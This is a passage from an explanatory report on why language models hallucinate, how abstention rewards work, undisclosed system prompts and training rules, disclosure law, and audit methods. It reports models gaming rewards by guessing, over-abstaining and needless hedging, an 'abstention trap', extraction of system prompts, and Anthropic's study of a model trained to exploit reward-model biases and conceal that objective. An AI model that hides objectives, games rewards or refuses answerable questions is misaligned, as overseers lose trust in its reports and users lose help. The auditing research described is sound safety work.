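The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues give in OpenAI's blog post on the paper show how much a penalty can matter. For every 100 questions, the formula gives these scores to o4-mini (24 right, 75 wrong, 1 declined) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (22 right, 26 wrong, 52 declined):

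| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04. But the newer model was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted, so at a penalty of 1 it also scores below zero and would have scored higher by declining every question.

The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to abstain. Reasoning before answering may also increase abstention. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* notes that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, perhaps because reasoning helped them notice what they didn't know. But reasoning isn't sufficient by itself, because o4-mini also reasons and almost never declined.

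### Objections to the argument

The formula is simple algebra and hard to dispute, but it is less certain that grading explains why models hallucinate. Santosh Vempala, who wrote the paper with Kalai and colleagues, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it. The paper includes no experiment that trains a model under two grading rules and compares the results.

One reason for doubt is that guessing raises scores very little on some tests. On SimpleQA, o4-mini attempted 51 more questions per hundred than gpt-5-thinking-mini and got only two more right. If the two models know about the same amount, those extra guesses were right about 4% of the time. A two-point gain can change a ranking, but it seems a weak incentive for a developer to tolerate 49 more errors per hundred questions. Several of the ten benchmarks are multiple-choice, and there the incentive is much stronger because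 a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

A scoreboard also affects training only indirectly, because developers choose methods and models that score well. The blog post says that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument applies more directly when the training reward depends on whether the answer is right, as it often does in reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, says that such rewards teach a model to be a good test-taker. This fits the results for Tülu 3, whose confident errors increased during its reinforcement learning stage.

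A stated threshold also works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and post-trained models tend to be overconfident. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answers but right only 60% of the time. If the threshold is 75%, it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Putting the penalty into training should help more than putting it into the question, because the training reward depends on whether the answer was right, regardless of the model's confidence.

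Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. With these categories, a birth date that is wrong by a day counts the same as a fatal dosage error, and a long biography with one mistake counts as wrong. A model can also express doubt by leaving out a detail, and they suggest "Sometime in autumn" as an alternative to a bluffed date.

Ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so the developer has to choose a default confidence threshold for everyone, even though people asking about a drug interaction need a higher one than people trying to recall a film title. Web search reduces errors, but right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

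### Teaching a model to decline

In the simplest training method, a developer asks the model a large set of questions, then pairs each one with the correct answer if the model seems to know it, or with "I don't know" if it doesn't. SFT on these examples teaches the model to tell the two kinds of question apart. *TIAR* names R-Tuning and Alignment for Honesty as methods of this type. They should counteract the problem Gekhman and colleagues found, in which training examples containing unfamiliar facts seem to teach a model to answer without any basis.

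These training examples suit only the model that produced them. A larger model trained on them may learn to respond "I don't know" to questions it could answer correctly, and a smaller model will learn to answer questions it lacks the information to answer.

Preference training takes several answers to the same question and teaches the model to prefer "I don't know" to the wrong ones. It also needs pairs that favour a right answer over "I don't know", or the model could satisfy every pair by declining every question. With DPO, the loss keeps falling as the model favours the preferred reply more strongly, so heavy training might make it abstain too often.

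*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for answering "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. It reports that changing the size of this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination across several models and datasets.

With a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0. This doesn't change which choice is best, so a reward of 0.75 for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. In general, if a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the reward for abstaining equals the confidence threshold.

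That describes the best policy, but training may never reach it. *KARL* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different rewards on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, and found that fixed rewards for right, wrong and declined answers often made models abstain more and more, in many cases until they declined every question.

The cause lies in how this kind of reinforcement learning compares replies. The model writes a group of replies to one question, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more probable. Suppose the rewards are 1 for right, 0 for declining and −1 for wrong, and the model writes eight replies to a hard question:

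1. Six replies are wrong and two say "I don't know", so the average is −0.75.
2. The two abstentions score 0.75 above the average and the wrong answers 0.25 below it, so training makes abstention more probable.
3. Because all questions share the same weights, the model also declines more often on questions it could have answered.
4. Eventually all eight replies to every question are "I don't know". They all score the same, no reply is above average, and the model stops learning.

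*KARL* calls this the "abstention trap". It found that most groups early in training contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and that these groups prevent gains in accuracy and can even reduce it. Its remedy is a reward that accounts for the limits of the model's knowledge. For instance, a developer could reward "I don't know" only when none of the model's other replies to the question is right.

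The two papers don't necessarily conflict. A fixed reward can set the right threshold in principle and still lead a model into the trap if the model starts out getting most questions wrong. Whether this happens may depend on the starting model and the difficulty of the questions.

### Long answers and stated confidence

A biography contains dozens of claims, and "I don't know" is a poor reply when a user asks for a biography. Training on long answers like this can base the reward on fact checking. FActScore uses people or a model to check a reply against a knowledge base, and SAFE uses internet searches. Researchers designed both methods to grade finished models, but a developer can also use the grade as a reward during training.

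If the reward is the share of claims that the checker supports, a reply with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.8, while a reply with two safe claims, both supported, scores 1, so the model learns to say very little. A better reward gives one point for each supported claim and subtracts p points for each unsupported one. The earlier rule then applies to each claim. With p = 3, the model should include a claim only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

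However, the model also learns the checker's mistakes. If the knowledge base lacks a true fact, training teaches the model to omit it, and the model may learn to prefer trivial claims that are easy to verify. An official source could make this worse on contested subjects. A model whose claims were checked against censored reference works during training would learn to omit true statements about Tiananmen while its factuality score rose.

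Rewards for stated confidence allow a model to give an uncertain answer and say how uncertain it is. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Damani and colleagues (2025) as one attempt to train models to express degrees of uncertainty. A simple reward of this kind is

reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence the model states. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model says 60%, its average reward is 0.36. If it says 95%, the average falls to about 0.24. For any answer, the model does best by stating the true probability, and a more reliable answer still earns more than a less reliable one. A model therefore gains nothing by choosing a bad answer and admitting that it is bad.

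Percentages don't always suit ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that says it is "1/365 certain" that somebody's birthday is 7 March, which is perfectly calibrated but useless.

### Good answers lost

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT could hedge even on easy questions. When asked what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. The team suspects that this habit arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned to favour hedging as a result.

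Hedging doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, attributed some to "experts", and added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. The reply sounds cautious, but InstructGPT accepted the question's false premise and invented the experts.

The downside of abstention depends on how many of the declined questions the model would have got right, so researchers need to find out how it would have answered them. Few published results include this comparison. Huang and colleagues came close when they told Qwen3-8B to answer only when certain and counted the right answers it lost.

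A model's ability to recognise when it should decline may depend less on its size than one would expect. The OpenAI blog post gives the example of a question in Māori: a small model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Models are most likely to answer wrongly, or to decline questions they could have answered, when their knowledge is partial.

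### Results from 2026

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, still guessed often. On AA-Omniscience, it got 57% of questions right and roughly 37% wrong, and declined or partly answered only about 6%. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, it would score about −54 per hundred questions. Still, its 57% accuracy must come mostly from knowledge, because blind guesses rarely succeed on questions without answer options. The website Live in the Future therefore goes too far when it uses these results to argue that the highest-scoring models are simply "the ones most willing to bluff".

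Later models seem to have improved. In the September 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones, at 44. So Astra answered at most 23% of the questions wrongly, and Fable 5.1 at least 23%. Better knowledge could explain some of the improvement over GPT-5.5, because these figures don't show how many questions each model declined.

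On the Arctic science test, which reported abstentions separately, the model called ChatGPT Astra declined most of the questions that had a valid option. If that model is GPT-6 Astra, a leading model now abstains too often rather than too rarely on at least one specialist subject. Progress has also been uneven, with hallucination rising slightly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions about public services, including benefits, tax and immigration. They did the work for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. They collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, and used a Qwen model to turn them into 22,066 questions with reference answers. The questions imitate the way people ask for advice on Reddit. The team graded the models' replies with a version of FActScore.

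Majithia and colleagues found that the models rarely declined to answer, wrote long replies and varied a lot in quality. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes some of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could send a parent to court unnecessarily. An open OpenAI model incorrectly answered that somebody raising an orphan could claim Guardian's Allowance only as the guardian of a child who had died. The length of the replies also caused errors, since they often added information that was not on the government's pages.

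The article also says that the chatbots attempted every question, whereas the paper's abstract says only that abstention was low. Every question came from a page that answers it, so a perfect model would never have needed to decline. The low abstention rate is a fault only because many of the answers were wrong. Three people checked the same 100 question-and-answer pairs, less than half a percent of the total, so some reference answers may be wrong too. Several of the models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, were old or small by the standards of early 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the best models now.

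The Open Data Institute recommends that AI services for the public be open about uncertainty and keep closely to sources such as gov.uk. An operator could put both rules in a system prompt, and the same benchmark could show whether they reduce errors or only make the model decline to answer more often.

No developer seems to have published the effect of a single behavioural constraint on factual accuracy. OpenAI's experiment on safe completions changed only the safety training, but it measured safety and helpfulness rather than factual accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues isolated one change by training InstructGPT with and without added pretraining text, but that change was a repair to the training method, not a behavioural rule. System cards usually compare a new model with the previous one, and the two differ in pretraining, size and hundreds of other choices. A lower hallucination rate could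 therefore come from a better rule about uncertainty or from the new model's greater factual knowledge.

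## Why users cannot see the rules

A user who gets a slanted or overconfident answer usually can't look up the rule behind it. Sometimes the developer has kept the rule private. In other cases there is no rule, because training produced the behaviour and nobody at the company has noticed it yet.

An undisclosed rule is a piece of text, such as a system prompt, the guidelines for the people who rate replies, or the scoring rules that a judge model applies during reinforcement learning. For example, a developer might tell its raters to mark down any reply about a medicine that doesn't send the user to a doctor. The developer could publish that instruction, or a court, a regulator or a leak could make it public against the developer's wishes.

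An unintended habit exists only in the weights. Suppose the same raters also prefer replies that mention brands they recognise. The trained model may then recommend well-known brands more often than the evidence warrants, although nobody wrote a rule about brands. Until someone finds the pattern, the company cannot disclose it, even if ordered to publish every internal rule. Many of the accuracy losses researchers have measured seem to be unintended in this way. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, wanted warmer replies with the same facts, but their models made more mistakes.

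### What a published specification leaves out

The best-known public rulebook is OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a major update in February 2025, says the document "defines how we want our AI models to behave". It includes a chain of command, which determines whose instructions the model follows when instructions from OpenAI, an operator and a user conflict. A speaker on the OpenAI Podcast said that the Model Spec is about 100 pages long and doesn't contain every detail of every policy. OpenAI aims to include the most important decisions and describe its intentions accurately.

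The Model Spec doesn't include the rater guidelines, reward models or training data that OpenAI uses to produce the behaviour it describes. Even if it did, readers still wouldn't know what the model had learned. A rule has to go through several steps before it affects an answer:

1. Staff write the rule, such as "don't flatter the user".
2. They turn it into example conversations, rating instructions or scoring rules, and have to decide what counts as flattery.
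3. Training makes high-scoring replies more probable, along with anything else those replies have in common.
4. The model applies what it has learned to questions unlike any in its training.

A rule can be lost or distorted at any step after the first. For example, OpenAI had a public rule against sycophancy, but its April 2025 update to GPT-4o still made the model flattering.

OpenAI has measured how often its models comply with the Model Spec. The rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The Instant models, which answer without long reasoning, scored somewhat lower than the Thinking models, at 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI acknowledges that some improvement over older models is expected, because the Model Spec has changed since it trained those models.

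On these figures, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed to comply with the Model Spec about one time in eight. The overall rate doesn't show which rules the model broke, and it may miss habits that the Model Spec doesn't mention. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test, but it had little reason to exaggerate its models' failures, so the results are good evidence that a model's trained behaviour can differ from its published rules.

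Anthropic publishes a similar document, called Claude's constitution. It describes the character and priorities Anthropic wants Claude to have, and relies more on explanations than on fixed rules. Anthropic uses the text in training, so it influences the weights more directly than an ordinary policy page does. However, it covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and Claude also receives more specific guidelines, not all of them public. Like the Model Spec, it describes what the developer intends, so readers can't tell from it how often the model behaves that way.

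### System prompts, published and extracted

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing prompts for its Grok chatbot in May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. These prompts don't show the instructions that operators add in other products built on the same models, or how the developers fine-tuned those models.

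Outsiders have extracted many other prompts by getting chatbots to reveal them. The best-known collection is *System Prompts Leaks*, by Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a self-described AI hobbyist from Iceland. It covers Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, among others. RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) describes a Washington Post article about the prompts, written by Kevin Schaul and published in spring 2026. According to a Greek report on the story, in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* ("System instructions"), the prompts Johnson extracted run from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot. Most of the instructions concern the chatbot's personality or company policy.

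All the instructions in the table come from system prompts, not fine-tuning. The last column gives each instruction's likely effect on the facts in an answer, judged only from its wording.

| Product | Instruction, paraphrased | Likely effect on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Never reproduce song lyrics, not even one verse | Withholds text the model may know |
| ChatGPT | Never use stock phrases such as "If you want" | None |
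| Codex | Never mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant | None, if the model judges relevance well |
| Grok | When asked for an opinion on a contested political subject, don't rely on Musk's views | May reduce a slant |
| Claude | Confirm that Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026 | Adds facts newer than the training data |

The last instruction shows that a hidden rule can make a model more accurate. Willison quotes it from a 2026 system prompt for Claude. It says that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, suspended access three days later because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July, and it tells Claude to confirm these events accurately and matter-of-factly. They happened after the model's training data ends, so Claude might have denied them without the instruction. But the account comes from Anthropic, which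 has an interest in how the episode sounds, and users can allow for that only if the instruction is public.

OpenAI added the goblin instruction to Codex to control an unintended habit from training. An article on in.gr suggests that the instruction solved the problem, but the same model could still mention goblins in any product without the instruction.

After Grok produced antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI removed an instruction that told the chatbot to say things as they are and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The removal suggests that xAI thought the instruction had contributed to the messages, but it doesn't prove that the instruction did. Grok's training may also have contributed.

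Critics complained that Grok often based its answers on Elon Musk's posts. A later system prompt included an instruction not to rely on the views of Musk or xAI, or on Grok's earlier answers, when asked for a personal opinion on a contested political subject that doesn't require a search. It isn't clear from the instruction whether xAI had once told Grok to consult Musk's posts or whether the model had learned to do so in training. Readers of a published prompt often can't tell what a rule was meant to fix.

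Anna Neumann, who researches system prompts, told the Washington Post that these prompts take priority over users' requests. Companies seem to revise them often. In his blog post *Claude's System Prompt* (2025), Drew Breunig found many "hotfixes" in an extracted prompt for Claude and wondered how Anthropic tracks them and whether it ever rewrites the prompt from scratch.

Extracted prompts are weaker evidence than published ones because a model can leave out instructions or make them up. The in.gr claim that AI companies don't publish their system prompts is too broad, since Anthropic and xAI publish some.

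Hidden prompts can also distort research. Many researchers test models through an API, a software connection that lets them write their own system prompt. In August 2025, Willison found signs that GPT-5 was receiving a hidden prompt even through the API. It seemed to include guidance on answer length, and he presumed that it overrode his own instructions. He wrote that he would be more comfortable with such a prompt "if I knew exactly what was in it". A researcher who believed there was no system prompt could mistake the effect of this guidance for a property of the model's weights. This could seriously affect a study of brevity such as Giskard's.

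### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on what they make public, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company earns a point for each item it discloses in enough detail. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before.

Three groups of indicators in the index are relevant to hidden rules. The four "behaviour policy" indicators cover which behaviours the developer permits or prohibits, what it wants replies to be like, the default system prompt for at least one product or service, and whether users can see the model's written reasoning. "Model mitigations" covers the safeguards developers add in post-training. "Data acquisition" covers the sources of training data, including the instructions for people who write new examples. It is the closest measure for post-training data, which the index does not score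 separately.

| Company | Total, out of 100 | Behaviour policy | Model mitigations | Data acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 100% | 80% | 25% |
| Google | 41 | 75% | 40% | 33% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 75% | 80% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 75% | 20% | 17% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 50% | 0% | 17% |
| xAI | 14 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 41 | 67% | 37% | 31% |

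The paper gives Anthropic's total as 43 in one passage, but 46 fits its other figures.

Companies disclose much more about how they want models to behave than about the data they use to train them. xAI scores three of the four points for behaviour policy but none of the points for data acquisition, so it hasn't adequately disclosed any instructions it gives to people who write training examples. OpenAI scores only one of the 12 points for data acquisition. Publishing a model's weights doesn't solve the problem, since DeepSeek and Alibaba both do so and still score below average overall.

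Eight of the 13 companies list the safeguards they add in post-training, and five of these link each safeguard to a particular risk. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish tests of how well the safeguards work, and no company releases what outsiders would need to repeat such tests. Because these indicators concern protection against risks, a company could earn every point without mentioning a rule about tone or political wording.

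The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 probably overstates how much companies have cut back on disclosure. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators and made several old ones stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team itself wrote the reports for Anthropic, DeepSeek and four others, and may have missed information that the companies could have pointed out. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer publishes how much computing power or energy it uses for training.

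The scores are also a limited guide to today's products. They cover models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4. A company can earn a point for its system prompt by publishing the default prompt for only one product or service, so its other prompts could remain private.

### The arguments for keeping rules private

Developers worry that publishing detailed rules would help people misuse their models. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some information, but reply that both companies had disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft. This suggests that a company can share useful security information with little or no loss. The case for secrecy is stronger for some rules than for others. Publishing the exact wording that triggers a biology filter could help someone get round it, but it's hard to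 see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that a model avoids discussing a politician. Secrecy also does little to stop determined attackers, because they can extract system prompts much as Johnson did.

A company may also keep its rating guidelines secret because it spent a lot on them and does not want rivals to have them. Vought (2025), in a memorandum for the American government's budget office, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, accepts a version of this argument and tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as weights. Yet IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources that go into its models, including data, and remains in business. IBM sells mainly to other companies, though, and they may demand such information before they buy. Members of the public rarely choose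 a chatbot for its data policy, so a company such as OpenAI would gain less from disclosure than IBM does.

Contracts can also prevent disclosure. Vought points out that agencies often buy models through resellers, which can provide only the information the developer is willing to share. Wan and colleagues generally still give a company the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about what the contract requires. Outsiders then know that information is missing and why.

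Breunig's hotfixes suggest a fourth reason, that rules change too often to publish. This is the weakest of the four, because every company in the index already publishes a log of changes to its models and could add dated versions of its prompts. Training rules would be harder to log, because a model may keep a habit long after the company has withdrawn the rule that produced it. The company would have to say which models it had trained under which version of the rules.

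Legal risk may matter as much as any of these reasons. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that publishing a model's risks could make it easier for customers to sue.

### The arguments for disclosure

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues for publishing rules because people need to understand "how and why AI is treating them the way it ..." so that they can question unfair treatment. It adds that clear expectations matter more as models become more capable. Pan and Xu's concern about Chinese models supports the argument, because users who know little about a subject can't correct for a slant they aren't aware of. Johnson told the Washington Post that he sometimes realised a model was following instructions not to be honest with him.

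Hardly anybody will read a 100-page specification or a 27,000-word prompt, but journalists and researchers can read them on everyone else's behalf, as the Washington Post's article showed. A product can also show users a short notice when a rule affects an answer, as GPT-5 did when it identified which details about fireworks it was leaving out. Such a notice would probably help more people than the full text.

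Disclosure also helps researchers. If a company says it penalises long answers, researchers can test whether short answers contain more errors. Without that disclosure, they have to guess which of many possible rules to test. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) describe growing demands from researchers and governments for companies to disclose system prompts. They also see signs of public interest in the online communities that extract prompts and in the attention that leaked collections receive.

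A more serious objection to publishing rules is that they could falsely reassure users. A company might publish a rule requiring political neutrality while its model still favours one side because of its training. Users might then trust the model more than if the company had said nothing. This is a reason to publish test results alongside the rules, as OpenAI did with its compliance rates, rather than to keep the rules secret.

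### American procurement rules

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan and forbids developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into their answers.

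The neutrality principle bans intentional political judgements unless they are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A developer could therefore comply by disclosing a slant instead of removing it, and a political bias that arose by accident in training might not breach the principle. The truth-seeking principle isn't limited to intentional behaviour, so an accidental tendency to state falsehoods could still be a problem for a vendor.

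Vought's memorandum of December 2025 tells agencies how to apply the order. They must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which says what customers may do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises the training, the known risks and the test results;
- guides for users; and
- a way to report answers that break the two principles.

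None of the four requires a vendor to hand over its system prompt or fine-tuning rules, although a card may summarise some of them.

An agency can ask for more information if it thinks its planned use requires it. It can ask what a developer did in pretraining and post-training that would affect "the factuality and grounding" of answers. It can also ask for system prompts, especially instructions about incomplete or disputed information, and for the types of output that filters restrict. A reseller may have to disclose its own fine-tuning, prompts or filters. The agency can also ask about changes a developer made to comply with another government's regulations, which would seem to cover the political rules in Chinese models.

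The memorandum therefore covers fine-tuning rules, but only when an agency chooses to ask about them. Even then, a developer may not realise that a rule is relevant. A company that trained a model to sound warmer might not list this as a step affecting factuality, because it meant to change only the tone. The information also goes to the agency, not the public. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

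The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how one agency has put this into its contracts. Its standard clause, issued in May 2026, requires more than the memorandum's minimum. If the department asks, a contractor must describe the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. The contractor must also give advance notice of material changes to training data, safety policies or moderation settings that are likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety.

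Under the clause, a contractor that adapts another company's model must, on request, disclose its fine-tuning and explain how it expects this to affect the model's behaviour. The clause doesn't clearly require the same of a developer that sells its own model. Its section on "pre- and post-training information" lists only prompts, safety policies, testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and doesn't mention rater guidelines, reward rules or training examples. A developer could argue that a reward for short answers isn't a safety policy, and so keep it private.

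The clause deals with unintended habits better than the order does. It bars a model's default answers from promoting or disadvantaging any political party, ideology or viewpoint, whether or not anyone intended this. Contractors must test for such bias, for instance with pairs of prompts that differ only in their political side, and must check every year that the model still complies. The department can withhold payment from a contractor that doesn't fix a violation. It exempts its management and operating contracts because, it says, the rules are hard to apply to research and development.

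### The European Union

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers that offer general-purpose models on the European market, with penalties due to apply a year later. Wan and colleagues note that the Act requires little public disclosure from these developers. The main exception is a public summary of the training data. This summary could show that a developer used human-written conversations without showing what the writers were told to favour.

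The Act requires more information in the technical documentation that a developer prepares for regulators, including the training methods, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. That wording is broad enough to cover some fine-tuning rules, such as a decision to reward short answers. But regulators receive the documentation only on request, and users have no right to see it.

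One way for developers to comply with the Act is to sign a code of practice, which encourages them to consider publishing some of the documentation but doesn't require it. Of the 13 companies in the index, seven had signed the whole code by late 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed, though the Act still applies to any models they offer in the European Union. Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the index, also helped write the code, so he has a stake in its success. He and the rest of the index team still believe the Act had done little to increase transparency by the time they finished scoring.

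The table shows how far each set of requirements reaches. Information about fine-tuning is the hardest to obtain under all of them.

| Requirement | System prompts | Filters | Fine-tuning rules | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office memorandum, minimum | Not required | Not required | Only what a model card summarises | The agency |
| Budget office memorandum, optional | Yes | Types of output restricted | Steps affecting factuality, and resellers' changes | The agency |
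| Energy Department clause | On request | Notice of material changes | Changes to another company's model, on request | The department |
| EU AI Act | Not named | Not named | Training methods and main design choices | Regulators on request, with a data summary for the public |

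## How outsiders can detect a hidden rule and measure its effect

An outsider's ability to learn about a hidden rule depends on their level of access. Anyone who can chat with the model can compare its answers. Someone who has the weights can also compare versions of the model or train new ones. The developer, or an auditor it cooperates with, can also read the training data and reward scores.

### Matched questions in a chat window

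The basic method is to ask pairs of questions that differ in only one feature, such as the subject, the language, the user's mood or a belief the user states, and compare the errors. Liu and colleagues used a similar method to study refusals, changing only the cities in requests for help with a petition.

It is hard to guess which feature to change. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, includes models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. An automated auditor rarely detected this in ordinary chats. Once output from another tool suggested that the user's employer mattered, the auditor compared users from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of these models.

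A higher error rate on one subject doesn't prove that a rule exists, because the subject may simply be harder. Suppose a model gets 10% of ordinary history questions wrong and 22% of questions on a suspect subject. A second model, which is thought to lack the rule, gets 12% and 15% wrong. The excess is

(22 − 10) − (15 − 12) = 9 percentage points

The second model's gap of 3 points estimates how much harder the subject is. The other 9 points could come from a rule, or from another difference between the models, such as the text they were trained on. If the second model has a weaker version of the same rule, 9 points will be too low an estimate of the rule's effect.

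Testing many features also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, an outsider who tests 20 features that make no difference will, on average, find an apparent effect in one of them. To guard against this, the outsider can retest any positive result with new questions.

Chat tests provide little evidence of where a rule is located. Comparing a company's app with its API can help, although the API may also have a hidden prompt, as Willison suspected with GPT-5.

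### Comparing versions of an open model

With open weights, a researcher can run the model without the company's system prompt or filters and compare it with its base model. To isolate the effect of one rule, though, the researcher has to train two copies that differ only in that rule.

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, turned such a comparison into a game. One team trained two similar models, but included a hidden harmful behaviour in the training data of only one, and another team tried to identify which one. The two models performed almost equally well on harmless data, so an ordinary benchmark would not have distinguished them. Standard tests also mostly missed the errors in Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models.

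Open weights can also help show whether a model is withholding a fact or never learned it. Casademunt and colleagues compiled more than 1,500 reference facts for their questions on censored Chinese subjects. Over ten ordinary replies to each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly supplied 26% of these facts. After further training that encouraged honesty in general, it supplied 73%.

The extra training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must already have learned the additional facts. The 47-point difference is therefore a rough minimum for the share of facts that the model knew but usually failed to state. This estimate applies only to these deliberately difficult questions.

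It is less clear why the training worked. Ordinary chat examples also made the models more truthful, so further training of many kinds may weaken the restriction. No method removed every false answer. The model may not have learned the facts that never appeared, or the methods may have failed to recover them. The reference list is also limited to facts GPT-4.1-mini could produce, since the team took them from its answers and used other models to check them.

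### Training data, reward scores and activations

An auditor with internal access can look for the cause directly by searching the training data and comparing reward scores. Both methods can reveal an unintended habit, as they did when OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose and refine possible biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours replies with redundant spacing or hallucinated content. Using its scores in RLHF could therefore teach a model to invent facts.

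Activations, the model's internal activity, are harder to interpret. An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder to check which features are active when the model behaves oddly. Mahmoud and colleagues used one to isolate features tied to refusal. The auditor still has to work out what each feature means and confirm the guess by testing the model's behaviour.

### Anthropic's auditing experiment

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a model. The model's objective was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things that users don't want. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of training:

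1. The model learned from synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and for film recommendations.
2. Further training rewarded the model for acting on most of these biases. The researchers held a few back to test whether the model would act on those too.
3. A last round of training taught the model to conceal its objective when questioned.

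Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned, and three of them found the objective. Those three could examine the weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, automated agents attempted the same task many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success, which supports the view that access matters. But Anthropic also used this task to develop the agents, so they may do worse on other tasks.

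Researchers can sometimes learn about a model's hidden rule without access to its weights. Marks and colleagues had a model write text outside its usual role as an assistant. One method of doing this revealed something about the model's biases in 11.4% of samples, and another did so in 1.2%. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, and the same two methods revealed almost nothing after the final stage of training. The team did find an internal feature that was active during many of the model's odd habits, such as adding needless decimal places and advising people to vote, but they aren't sure it would have led an auditor to the hidden objective.

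### Success rates in later audits

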